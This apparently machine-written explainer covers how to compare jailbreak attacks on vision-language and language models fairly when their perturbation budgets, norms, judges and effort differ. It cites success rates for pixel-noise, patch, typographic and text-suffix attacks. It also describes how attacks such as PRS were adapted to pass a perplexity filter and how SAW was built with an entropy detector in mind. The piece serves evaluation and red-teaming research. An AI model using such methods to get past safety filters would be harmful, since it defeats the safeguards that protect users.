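# Comparing jailbreak methods fairly when their perturbation budgets differ

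## Jailbreaks, perturbation budgets and attack success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained AI model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The first jailbreaks were text written by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also built them from images and sound. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, may refuse a harmful request sent as text alone but answer it when a slightly altered image is included. Researchers usually summarize such an attack with one number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds.

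Two of these results are hard to compare because their perturbation budgets differ. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reported an ASR of 75.5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its attack could change each colour value in the image by up to 32 of 255 levels, written as ε = 32/255. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) used another method and reported 69.5% at ε = 8/255 and 76.5% at ε = 16/255. Both attacks altered a single image and targeted LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, and both papers used the same classifier to judge success.

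The second may be the stronger attack, since it scores a point more with half the alteration, but the test conditions differed. Kim and colleagues attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of the model with 5,000 optimisation steps, while Li and colleagues attacked the 7-billion version with 2,500. The one-point gap is also only two requests out of 200, and Kim and colleagues' own repeat runs vary by about two points. Nobody can rank 69.5% at 8/255 against 75.5% at 32/255 without knowing how each score changes as ε grows.

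### Judges and success rates

A person, a classifier or another language model judges whether a response counts as a success, and the choice of judge can affect the score more than the choice of attack. Kim and colleagues scored their attack with four judges. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe, gave the 75.5%. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 10, and counting only the 10s as successes gave 51.2%. Two classifiers of abusive language, the Perspective API and Detoxify, gave 16.0% and 14.2%. These two measure insults, threats and obscenity, so they give low scores to politely worded instructions for a crime.

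Attack success rates also need a baseline. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.2% of the model's answers to HarmBench as unsafe with the unaltered picture and about 75% with the attack, so the attack added about 36 points.

ASR also depends on whether partial answers count as successes. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) sorts responses into refusal, misunderstanding, partial answer and compliance, over five attempts per request. For one of its attacks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.7% of responses complied and another 33.8% were partial answers. The attack's ASR is therefore 9.7% if only compliance counts, or 43.5% if partial answers count too.

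### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. For example, *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) separately specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and what behaviour the attacker wants from the model.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make a chosen output more likely. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranks white-box access as the most demanding condition an attack can require. A black-box attacker, who lacks this access, must either work from the model's responses alone or prepare the image on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target.

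An image optimised on the target model can succeed much more often than one optimised on another model. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) measured how often an earlier LLaVA model produced toxic text on a set of provocative prompts. The rate was 9.2% without an attack, 17.9% with an image optimised on another VLM, MiniGPT-4, and 52.3% with an image optimised on LLaVA itself. For each pair of models, though, the paper reported the strongest result from four distortion limits, so the two attack rates may come from different budgets.

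The two attacks from the opening are white-box, and both use a universal perturbation, which is one altered image meant to work across many requests. A per-request attack makes a new one for each request. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets a harder goal than either, a single image that works with any harmful request on models the attacker could not use while making it. A universal perturbation spreads its optimization steps over many requests. Kim and colleagues' 5,000 steps over 200 HarmBench requests come to 25 per request, while a per-request attack that took 5,000 steps for each would need a million in total.

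### Measuring distortion

Distortion is the measured size of the change an attack makes to an input. Researchers use a norm to combine many small changes into one size. Suppose an image has three grey pixels with the values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and an attack changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The changes are +3, −4 and 0.

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.
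- The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed, here 2.

Another attack might leave the first two pixels unchanged and move the third from 200 to 212. Its norms would be 12, 12 and 1. This change is smaller by ℓ0 but much larger by the other two norms, so which perturbation is smaller depends on the norm chosen.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distortion an attack may cause. Image-jailbreak studies usually state it in the ℓ∞ norm, as a fraction of 255 because pixel values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. At ε = 16/255, each colour value may move up to 16 levels in either direction, so a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 112 to 144. All the values may move that far at once, and a 336 × 336 colour image has 338,688 of them. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) points out that at ε = 1/255 the only possible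 changes are −1, 0 and 1.

There is no agreed perturbation budget. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) uses 16/255 for its main experiments and 8/255 as a smaller budget, while *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports results at 16/255 and 32/255.

The distortion in the finished file can also differ from the stated budget. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes a check of 120,000 attacked images after they were saved in 8-bit form. None exceeded the budget of 8/255, but 6.1% were identical to the originals, mostly because rounding had erased the changes. Li and colleagues found that their own images slightly exceeded the budget, with largest measured changes of 9, 17 and 33 levels for budgets of 8, 16 and 32. Equal ℓ∞ budgets also do not guarantee equal ℓ2 distortion. When Li and colleagues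 compared their images with those from Qi and colleagues' method at 16/255, the ℓ2 distortions differed slightly, at 9.92 and 9.61.

A patch budget instead limits where the attacker may change the image and leaves the size of each change free. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tests a patch that replaces the top 84 rows of a 336 × 336 image, a quarter of the picture. Area alone doesn't fully describe a patch budget, because it also matters whether the patch stays in one place. When Bailey and colleagues tried to force a model to output one fixed sentence, a stationary patch covering 7% of the pixels succeeded 95% of the time, but a patch whose position varied at random had to cover 51% of the pixels to reach a similar success rate.

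A border budget limits the width of a frame added around the picture. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared border and pixel budgets by simulating 256 AI agents chatting in pairs. They gave one agent an altered image and counted how many agents had produced a chosen harmful output by the 16th round. In the harder of their two settings, a border six pixels wide led 89.0% of the agents to produce the output, and pixel noise at 8/255 led 89.3% to do so. These nearly equal scores don't show that the two changes are equally large, because there is no way to convert pixels of border into levels of noise.

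### Searching inside the budget

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Qi and colleagues adopted from Madry and colleagues' earlier work on adversarial examples. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the wanted output. PGD then takes many small steps, each time computing the gradient and shifting the pixel values in the direction that lowers the loss. If a step leaves a value more than ε from the original or outside the valid range of 0 to 255, PGD moves it to the nearest permitted value, which is called projection. With a budget of 16/255, for example, a value that started at 100 and has reached 116 may step to 117, and the projection returns it to 116. Mathematicians call the set of all images within ε of the original a ball, and PGD searches for a low loss inside it.

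PGD is a fixed-budget attack: it seeks the best result within a given ε. Write x for the original image, δ for the change and L for the loss, and the problem is

minimise L(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm attack turns this round and seeks the smallest perturbation that succeeds. If J(x + δ) equals 1 when the judge counts the model's response as a success and 0 when it does not, the problem becomes

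minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to J(x + δ) = 1,

which calls for algorithms of its own.

The minimum distance for each request gives more information than the success rate at a single budget. Suppose that the smallest successful changes for three requests are 3/255, 7/255 and 20/255. An ideal fixed-budget attack would succeed on two of the three at 8/255 and on all of them at 32/255. We can work out both results, and the result at any other ε, from the three distances, but we can't work out the distances from the success rate at 8/255 alone.

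### Effort as a separate budget

The effort budget is the compute, queries or time an attack may spend, and it is independent of ε. Kim and colleagues changed pixel values in steps of 1/255, so a value could reach the limit of 32/255 after 32 steps, but they ran 5,000. They used the remaining steps to search for a better combination of changes within the same limit. In a test of different step counts on HarmBench, with ε unchanged, the ASR was 53.0% after 1,000 steps and 77.5% after 5,000, though it did not rise steadily in between.

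Steps are only a rough measure of computation. Qi and colleagues gave an image attack and a text attack 5,000 iterations each, and the text attack needed about 12 times as much computation. For black-box attacks, the natural unit is the target call, which is one response generated by the model under attack. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) list the number of queries and the time taken, along with ASR, as measures for evaluating attacks.

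Researchers can hold effort constant while varying ε. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives every method 1,000 gradient steps at every ε, though the attacks it tests spoil a model's descriptions of images and are not jailbreaks.

### The main families of multimodal attack

Attacks on models that take images or sound differ in what they change, and this determines whether an attack has an ε.

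| Family | What the attacker changes | How to state its size |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded pixel noise | Every pixel, by a little | ε in a norm, such as 16/255 |
| Unconstrained image | Every pixel, to any value | No limit |
| Patch or border | One region, to any value | Area or width in pixels |
| Typographic image | Readable text in the picture | No natural ε |
| Audio noise | The sound wave | Amplitude, or noise relative to signal |
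| Joint image and text | The picture and the wording | One limit for each part |

Bailey and colleagues regard the unconstrained image as the most relevant case for jailbreaks, since a user who jailbreaks their own assistant controls the whole input. In their tests, unconstrained attacks succeeded 64% of the time, against 92% at both 8/255 and 16/255, so the optimisation failed to find stronger attacks that were available to it. They suspect that it had learned to reproduce the exact replies in its training examples, which only agreed to help, without getting the model to answer the question.

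A typographic attack puts the request into an image as readable text. One example is FigStep, which both Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues discuss. The pixel distance between such an image and a blank page would depend mostly on the size of the lettering. Pixel distance is also a poor measure for the visual ciphers and riddles in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, which rely on the content of the picture. Some attacks belong to more than one family. HADES, for example, combines optimised pixel noise with typographic and AI-generated images.

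Audio has a similar divide. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) classes attacks as semantic, acoustic, signal or embedding attacks, and notes that some studies convert text jailbreaks to speech while others manipulate the sound itself. Noise added to a recording has a measurable size, but an ε for a sound wave isn't comparable to 16/255 for an image. A text jailbreak read aloud has no ε, for the same reason that a typographic image has none.

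Joint attacks change the image and the text together. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), these coordinated changes have outperformed attacks on the image or text alone. The stated ε for a joint attack limits only the change to the image. Kim and colleagues combined their altered image with two different strings of added text and tested both combinations on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. With the same image budget of 32/255, the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 61.5% for one combination and 69.6% for the other.

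## How a comparison at one budget picks the wrong winner

The choice of budget can decide which of two attacks looks stronger, as this invented example shows. Attacks A and B try to jailbreak the same model, starting from the same four inputs. This table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distortion, in 255ths, at which each attack succeeds on each input.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
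| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Attack B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

At ε = 4/255, for example, A succeeds on inputs 1 and 2, and B succeeds on inputs 1, 2 and 3. Counting in the same way at five budgets gives these success rates:

| ε | Attack A | Attack B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 25% | 0% | A |
| 4/255 | 50% | 75% | B |
| 8/255 | 75% | 75% | Tie |
| 16/255 | 100% | 75% | A |
| 32/255 | 100% | 100% | Tie |

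A test only at 4/255 would show B ahead by 25 points, one only at 8/255 would show no difference, and one only at 16/255 would show A ahead by 25 points. Each result is correct for its own budget, but none of them shows that one attack is stronger in general, since A needs less distortion on inputs 1 and 4 while B needs less on input 3.

### Three faults in the choice of budget

The simplest mistake is to compare attacks that had different budgets. Suppose one paper tests A at 8/255 and reports 75% success, and another tests B at 32/255 and reports 100%. B's 25-point lead comes entirely from its larger budget, because the two attacks tie at both budgets. Ranking Kim and colleagues' result at 32/255 above Li and colleagues' at 8/255 would risk the same error.

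Even when both attacks have the same budget, that budget may favour one of them. B's inventors could test both attacks at 4/255, A's inventors could test both at 16/255, and each comparison would look fair. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers who develop a method at one ε may end up with a method that does well there. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, saw a possible sign of this in defences. For two of the models they tested, the error rate began to rise at a different pace at about the ε used in training.

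The remaining fault is to report each method at its own best budget. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that classify tabular data, chose budgets in a similar way. For each attack, it found the budget ε at which the success rate stopped rising, then used the value that came up most often across models and datasets. It gave three attacks a budget of 0.3 and three a budget of 1. It then compared how noticeable the attacks' changes were, although it had allowed some attacks more than three times as much change as others.

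In the invented example, the same rule would test A at a budget of 16/255, where it reaches 100% success, and B at 4/255, where its success rate first levels off, at 75%. A would win by 25 points, and readers would not learn that B beats A at 4/255. Qi and colleagues' transfer results have a related problem because each is the best result from four budgets.

### Why one result can't settle the order

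If we plot success against ε, each attack has a rising curve, and the lead changes wherever two curves cross, which can happen any number of times. Risse and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers. For any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, we can construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. A lead at one budget therefore doesn't guarantee a lead at any other, however close.

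Crossings also happen with real models. Risse and colleagues compared four ways of training a classifier to resist attack, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, had the lowest error rate of the four at ε = 1/255 (38%) and narrowly the highest at 8/255 (92%). Both budgets are within the usual range for CIFAR-10, which is 10/255 or less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already recommended plotting results against the budget, but 12 of the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

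In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 image classifiers built to resist attack, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They ranked the models at ten budgets by robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. When they measured distortion in the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget changed. In the ℓ∞ norm, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places.

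A model can lead by a wide margin at one budget and fall behind at larger ones. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a model trained only against ℓ∞ changes had 70.3% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while a model trained against three norms at once had 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more robust. The two scored nearly the same, 59.5 and 60.4, on an index based on the area under the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

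Some of the other changes in rank may mean less. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, three of the ten models had robust accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. The highest and lowest differ by only nine images out of 1,000, so a small change in accuracy could reorder all three. Scionis and colleagues also found only one pair of ℓ∞ curves that crossed above the usual budget, so the ImageNet models probably change rank mostly at smaller budgets.

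### From ranking defences to ranking attacks

Scionis and colleagues ranked defences, but researchers rank attacks from the same kind of measurement. Take one model and one attack, and write d(x) for the smallest distortion with which the attack succeeds on input x, with d(x) = 0 if the model fails without any attack. Then

success rate at ε = share of inputs with d(x) ≤ ε,

robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

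The two shares add up to 100%, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, uses one type of curve to describe both how robust a classifier is and how effective an attack is. To rank defences, researchers keep the attack the same and compare the curves for different models. To rank attacks, they keep the model the same and compare the curves for different attacks. The curves can cross in either case.

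How often attacks change places is a separate question, which needs its own evidence. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, ran four attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at several ℓ∞ budgets. They compared PGD with C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner; APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size; and SDM, their new method. Three of the budgets give three different orders:

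| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.5% | 56.6% | 92.1% |
| C&W | 32.6% | 56.3% | 90.9% |
| APGD | 31.8% | 57.3% | 92.9% |
| SDM | 33.2% | 58.8% | 92.6% |

C&W comes second at 4/255 but last at the two larger budgets. SDM leads at 4/255 and 8/255, but APGD overtakes it at 16/255. Liu and colleagues state that SDM performs best at every budget, but their results contradict this from 16/255 upwards. Their main ℓ∞ comparisons use 8/255, where SDM is 1.5 points ahead of APGD. APGD leads by only 0.3 points at 16/255, so this reversal makes little practical difference.

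Liu and colleagues' ℓ2 results include a much larger reversal. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes, C&W beat PGD by 63.2% to 60.8% at ε = 0.5, but PGD led by 98.3% to 88.9% at ε = 2.0. Raising ε further, to 3.0, added only 0.1 points to C&W's score.

Curves can cross because attacks use their budgets differently. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that transfer images from a surrogate model to the target. Most gained at a similar rate as ε grew, so their curves were roughly parallel. Four attacks were far ahead at large budgets, but their success fell more than the others' as the budget shrank. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a difference in method. These four are meant to change what the picture appears to show, which takes a lot of distortion, while the others add irregular noise that raises the model's error in any way possible.

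They illustrate this with a photograph of a dam. At ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255), an attack of the more common type made the model answer "groyne", a similar structure, but the model still recognised the dam after each of the four unusual attacks. At ε = 0.04 (about 10/255), those four attacks shifted the model's attention from the dam to other features.

All of these results come from image classifiers. Readers can look for crossings between jailbreak attacks only where papers report several budgets, as Li and colleagues do. Attack effort, such as the number of steps, can also change a ranking. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lengthened an attack from 10 steps to 200 at the same ε. One model's survival rate fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while another's fell by only 2 percentage points.

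### When one standard budget is enough

There is still a good case for a single standard ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for defences with fixed budgets. These are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm for ImageNet. The leaderboard had more than 120 entries when the paper described it. Every model in a given ranking faces the same budget, so developers can't choose the budget that most favours their model, and readers don't have to compare scores from different budgets.

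A shared test can also catch errors larger than those caused by crossing curves. One defence's developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every model, reduced this to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it further to 7.4% by repeating one of the four from more starting points. A curve drawn with the original weak attack would have been wrong at every budget where that attack missed changes that would have fooled the model.

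Testing at one budget also takes less compute. AutoAttack scores one ε at a time, so a curve with ten points takes ten runs. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, a single run needed up to 7,566 passes through the model per image. The difference is smaller with minimum-norm attacks, because one run produces the whole curve.

The particular values are harder to justify. Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, which chose them so that no permitted change should alter a picture's correct label. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that this reasoning would support other values just as well, and found no rigorous argument for the usual ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch almost all of the images AutoAttack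 produces at that budget. The original reasoning is weaker still for jailbreaks, since an altered image can make a model answer a harmful request whether or not the picture keeps its label.

Any single ε is enough to rank two attacks when one curve lies above the other throughout. Suppose A needed a distortion of 4 instead of 8 on input 3. A would then lead at 2/255 and 16/255 and tie at the other three budgets, so B could not win at any ε.

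In a real case that comes close, Zheng and colleagues tested score-based attacks, which use the probabilities that the target model returns, at budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. Four attacks that also used a surrogate model did better than the rest at most budgets, but a comparison at either end of the range would not have shown their advantage. At 1/255 the best of the four succeeded 31% of the time, and so did Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. At 32/255 all but one of the attacks tested reached 100%. A standard ε therefore has to avoid budgets where nearly all the attacks fail or nearly all succeed.

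Even when the order is the same at every budget, the size of the lead depends on ε. In the altered example, A leads by 25 points at 16/255 but has no lead at 8/255. A single score also can't show whether the curves cross at another budget, so researchers need to test the methods at several budgets before they can justify reporting only one.

That check doesn't always require a full evaluation. Scionis and colleagues compared an established defence, tested with 12,000 passes per image, with a candidate tested with only 4,000. The candidate's ℓ∞ robust-accuracy curve was already below the established defence's at every budget. Further searching could only lower it by finding smaller successful changes, so they could reject the candidate after a third of the passes.

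## Deciding which limit on the attacker to hold equal

An obvious objection to measuring jailbreaks by their distortion is that users who jailbreak their own chatbots can upload any image and have nobody to hide it from. On this view, a comparison at equal ε holds constant something that no attacker cares about.

The objection is older than image jailbreaks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised it about attacks on classifiers. They sorted attackers by what they may submit:

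- an indistinguishable change to a given input, which no person could detect
- a content-preserving change, which may be obvious as long as the content survives
- a non-suspicious input, which may be anything that looks real to a person
- a content-constrained input, which may be anything that carries a required payload, such as the advert in a spam email
- an unconstrained input

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that people couldn't notice, and found no compelling example. People who pirate a boxing match can crop the video or re-film a screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had limited the attacker to small ℓp changes to a randomly chosen input.

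In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied the point to multimodal models. They note that a malicious user has no need to be "stealthy", while a malicious third party who plants data for an honest user's assistant to read may face stricter limits. Their image attack started from random noise with an arbitrarily large ε, so there was no picture to preserve. They saw "no inherent reason" to minimise distortion but reported it to show how easy the attacks were.

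The attack succeeded every time on all of their models, so distortion was the only result that separated them. The average ℓ2 distortion was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. The other models' averages are 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's, although the paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable. The search stopped at the first success, so smaller changes may also have worked.

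Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the limit suited classifiers better than language models. For a classifier, a small ε helps ensure that the picture keeps its correct label. A language model should never give harmful instructions, whatever the input, so a jailbreak counts no matter how much the attacker changed.

### Where distortion still matters

Distortion does matter when the attacker needs somebody else to pass the image on. Bailey and colleagues justify their ℓ∞ limit by arguing that an altered image that looks harmless might trick a person into sending it to their assistant. Even then, ε is rarely a hard limit. Gilmer and colleagues point out that attackers may benefit from a subtler change but can try a more visible one if it fails.

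Even a malicious user has a reason to limit changes to an image, because a filter may detect them. In *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a detector that repeatedly splits an image into two regions and compares their entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. A large gap suggests that someone has added something to one part of the image. They tested the detector on HADES and on their own attack, SAW, which blends text into a generated illustration.

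On Google's Gemini, HADES succeeded on 25% of requests and SAW on 17%, but SAW was much harder to detect. Kao and colleagues scored their detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attack image above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five topics, AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 for HADES but only 0.45 to 0.62 for SAW. HADES is therefore the stronger attack on an unfiltered model, but probably the weaker one when this detector screens its inputs. The comparison favours SAW, though, because Kao and colleagues designed SAW with the detector in mind, while HADES is older than the detector. They also acknowledge that many techniques could get around the detector, and they tested it only on images without ordinary noise.

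Researchers can also use ε to measure how fragile a model is, whether or not any attacker would stay within it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that limits make a test informative, because an attacker with no limits can usually defeat every defence. Rando and colleagues agree that ℓp limits allowed quantitative comparison. They recommend narrow, formal problems for papers that aim at scientific understanding, and accept looser ones for papers that expose a real danger.

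Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, helped introduce the small-perturbation test as a toy problem, hoping that solutions to it would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly on the test and did not seem to generalise. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, which was built to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they let an attacker alter the background freely, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. Random lines drawn across the digits also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

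This argument has less force against using ε to rank attacks. A defence has to work against whatever attackers do, but a comparison of two search methods only needs both to search the same space. Comparing attacks at equal ε can show which method finds better images within a small space, but not which would be more useful to someone who can upload anything.

### What each measure misses

The ℓp norms compare images pixel by pixel, which is not how people see them. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large distance in any ℓp norm. Gilmer and colleagues also reproduce a set of images that are equally far from an original in ℓ2, though some look far more altered than others. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who may rotate an image to evade a copyright detector.

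Patch area doesn't measure how conspicuous a patch is, so a square of coloured static counts the same as an ordinary advert of equal size. Area is still the right limit when something outside the attacker's control fixes it. Bailey and colleagues considered such a case, in which an attacker controls one image on a website and an assistant then sees that image in a screenshot.

Two other measures are designed to approximate human perception. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained neural network and measures how much its internal activations differ. But a small shift can lower SSIM too, and an attacker may be able to fool the network behind LPIPS. Both measures also need an original image for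 comparison, so they can't be used on a typographic image made from scratch.

For audio, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) defines a jailbreak as a recording within distance ε of an original, without naming the norm. Researchers often use the signal-to-noise ratio instead, which compares the power of the recording with the power of the added noise. At 20 decibels, the recording has 100 times the power of the noise. The ratio is an average over the whole recording, so it doesn't show when the noise occurs. Noise packed into a tenth of a second of a ten-second recording gives the same ratio as noise with the same total energy spread evenly, though it is 100 times as powerful while it lasts. The ratio also doesn't measure how suspicious a recording sounds. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a nearly unchanged recording would really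 be than a brief, unintelligible sound.

Text has no small changes in the sense that pixels do, so researchers count or score words:

- **Suffix length** is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attack adds. Bailey and colleagues gave their text attack 32 tokens because, by their count, an image takes up 32 tokens in LLaVA. This equalises the space in the model's input but not the freedom within it, since each text token must come from a fixed vocabulary.
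- **Edit distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It misses meaning. Schwinn and colleagues note that simple rewordings of a request had got past most leading models, and some of these change only a few words.
- **Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high. The score depends on the language model, so researchers can't compare perplexities from different ones.

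*OpenRT* (2026), a framework for testing multimodal models, measured the perplexity of many text attacks and found that it did not correlate with success. An attack called Mousetrap succeeded 97.5% of the time with a perplexity of 17.0, while SeqAR succeeded 25% of the time with a perplexity of 4.2. These results don't show how often Mousetrap would succeed if its perplexity had to stay below 4.2, because each attack ran at whatever perplexity it produced. The framework instead limits ε for white-box image attacks, so the text and image results have no common scale.

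### The N-gram perplexity threat model

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity as a shared limit for text attacks, much as ε is used for image attacks. It computes perplexity with a bigram model, a table of how often each token follows each other token, instead of a neural network. The same table works for every target model, and anyone can look up which token pairs raised a text's perplexity.

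They filled the table from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, forum posts and scientific papers. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a),

and they add 1 to every pair's count so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. To score a prompt, they slide a window of eight tokens along it. Each window contains seven neighbouring pairs, with probabilities P₁ to P₇, and its perplexity is

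PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

For example, if all seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. It rises to about 13,900 if two of them are rare pairs with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and to about 51,800 if three are.

Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary text. They scored 10 million windows that they had kept out of the table and chose 38,276, the value that 99.9% of those windows stayed below. The filter allows a prompt only if all its windows are below this value, so the window with three rare pairs would be enough to reject it. The filter also accepted 99.9% of a separate set of 27,630 everyday instructions.

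They then adapted five attacks so that each one's search kept only candidates that pass the filter. PRS and GCG replace individual tokens, PRS by random trial and GCG using gradients. PAIR and AutoDAN use a second language model to rewrite text, and BEAST samples its added text from the target model. The table gives average success rates over ten models on 300 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
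|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% for the original GCG attack with the filter, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates and not their average.)

With the filter in place, AutoDAN seems to be the best of the five original attacks and PRS the worst. Once the attacks are adapted, PRS leads by 58 points. The filter had little effect on the attacks that other researchers had designed to be fluent, but those attacks were weak to begin with.

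The limit is loose. On Llama-2-7B, adaptation cut the median bigram perplexity of the PRS prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold, but the text that PRS added still looked like jumbled words. Boreiko and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold that only 95% of ordinary text would pass. With that threshold, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the first 50 requests for the same model, compared with 62% at the usual threshold. A ranking at one perplexity threshold can therefore mislead in the same way as a ranking at one ε.

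The threshold also suits English better than many other languages. Boreiko and colleagues tested the filter on the harmful requests with no attack applied, and it rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% when translated into German and 69% when translated into Finnish.

Suffix length would have been a poor basis for comparing these attacks, because it leaves out the long, ready-made template that PRS puts around the request. GCG adds 20 tokens and PRS optimises 25, so their budgets would have looked nearly equal.

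### Why attacks need re-optimising for each limit

The original PRS attack scored 0% with the filter because its search did nothing to avoid rare pairs of tokens. The same mismatch occurs when researchers optimise an image attack for one norm and score it in another.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and an attack succeeds once it lowers the loss by 40. Changing the first pixel lowers the loss by 7 per level, and changing the second lowers it by 1 per level. An ℓ∞ limit restricts only the largest change, so the best ℓ∞ attack changes both pixels equally. Changing each by 5 levels is enough, because 5 × 7 + 5 × 1 = 40. The best ℓ2 attack concentrates on the more sensitive pixel, changing it by 5.6 levels and the other by 0.8.

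| Attack | Changes | ℓ∞ distortion | ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for ℓ∞ | 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Optimised for ℓ2 | 5.6 and 0.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Each attack performs best under the norm it was designed for. The ℓ∞ attack changes even a pixel that hardly matters by the full 5 levels, because its limit applies to each pixel value separately. These changes add to the ℓ2 distortion, and the increase can be much larger in an image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, most of them unimportant. Since the ℓ∞ attack wasn't designed to limit ℓ2 distortion, a researcher should rerun it with an ℓ2 limit before ranking it against ℓ2 attacks, rather than measure the ℓ2 distortion of its finished images.

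### Comparing bounded noise with readable text

Attacks with different kinds of constraints are harder to compare. For example, a researcher may want to know whether pixel noise at 16/255 is a stronger attack than a typographic image.

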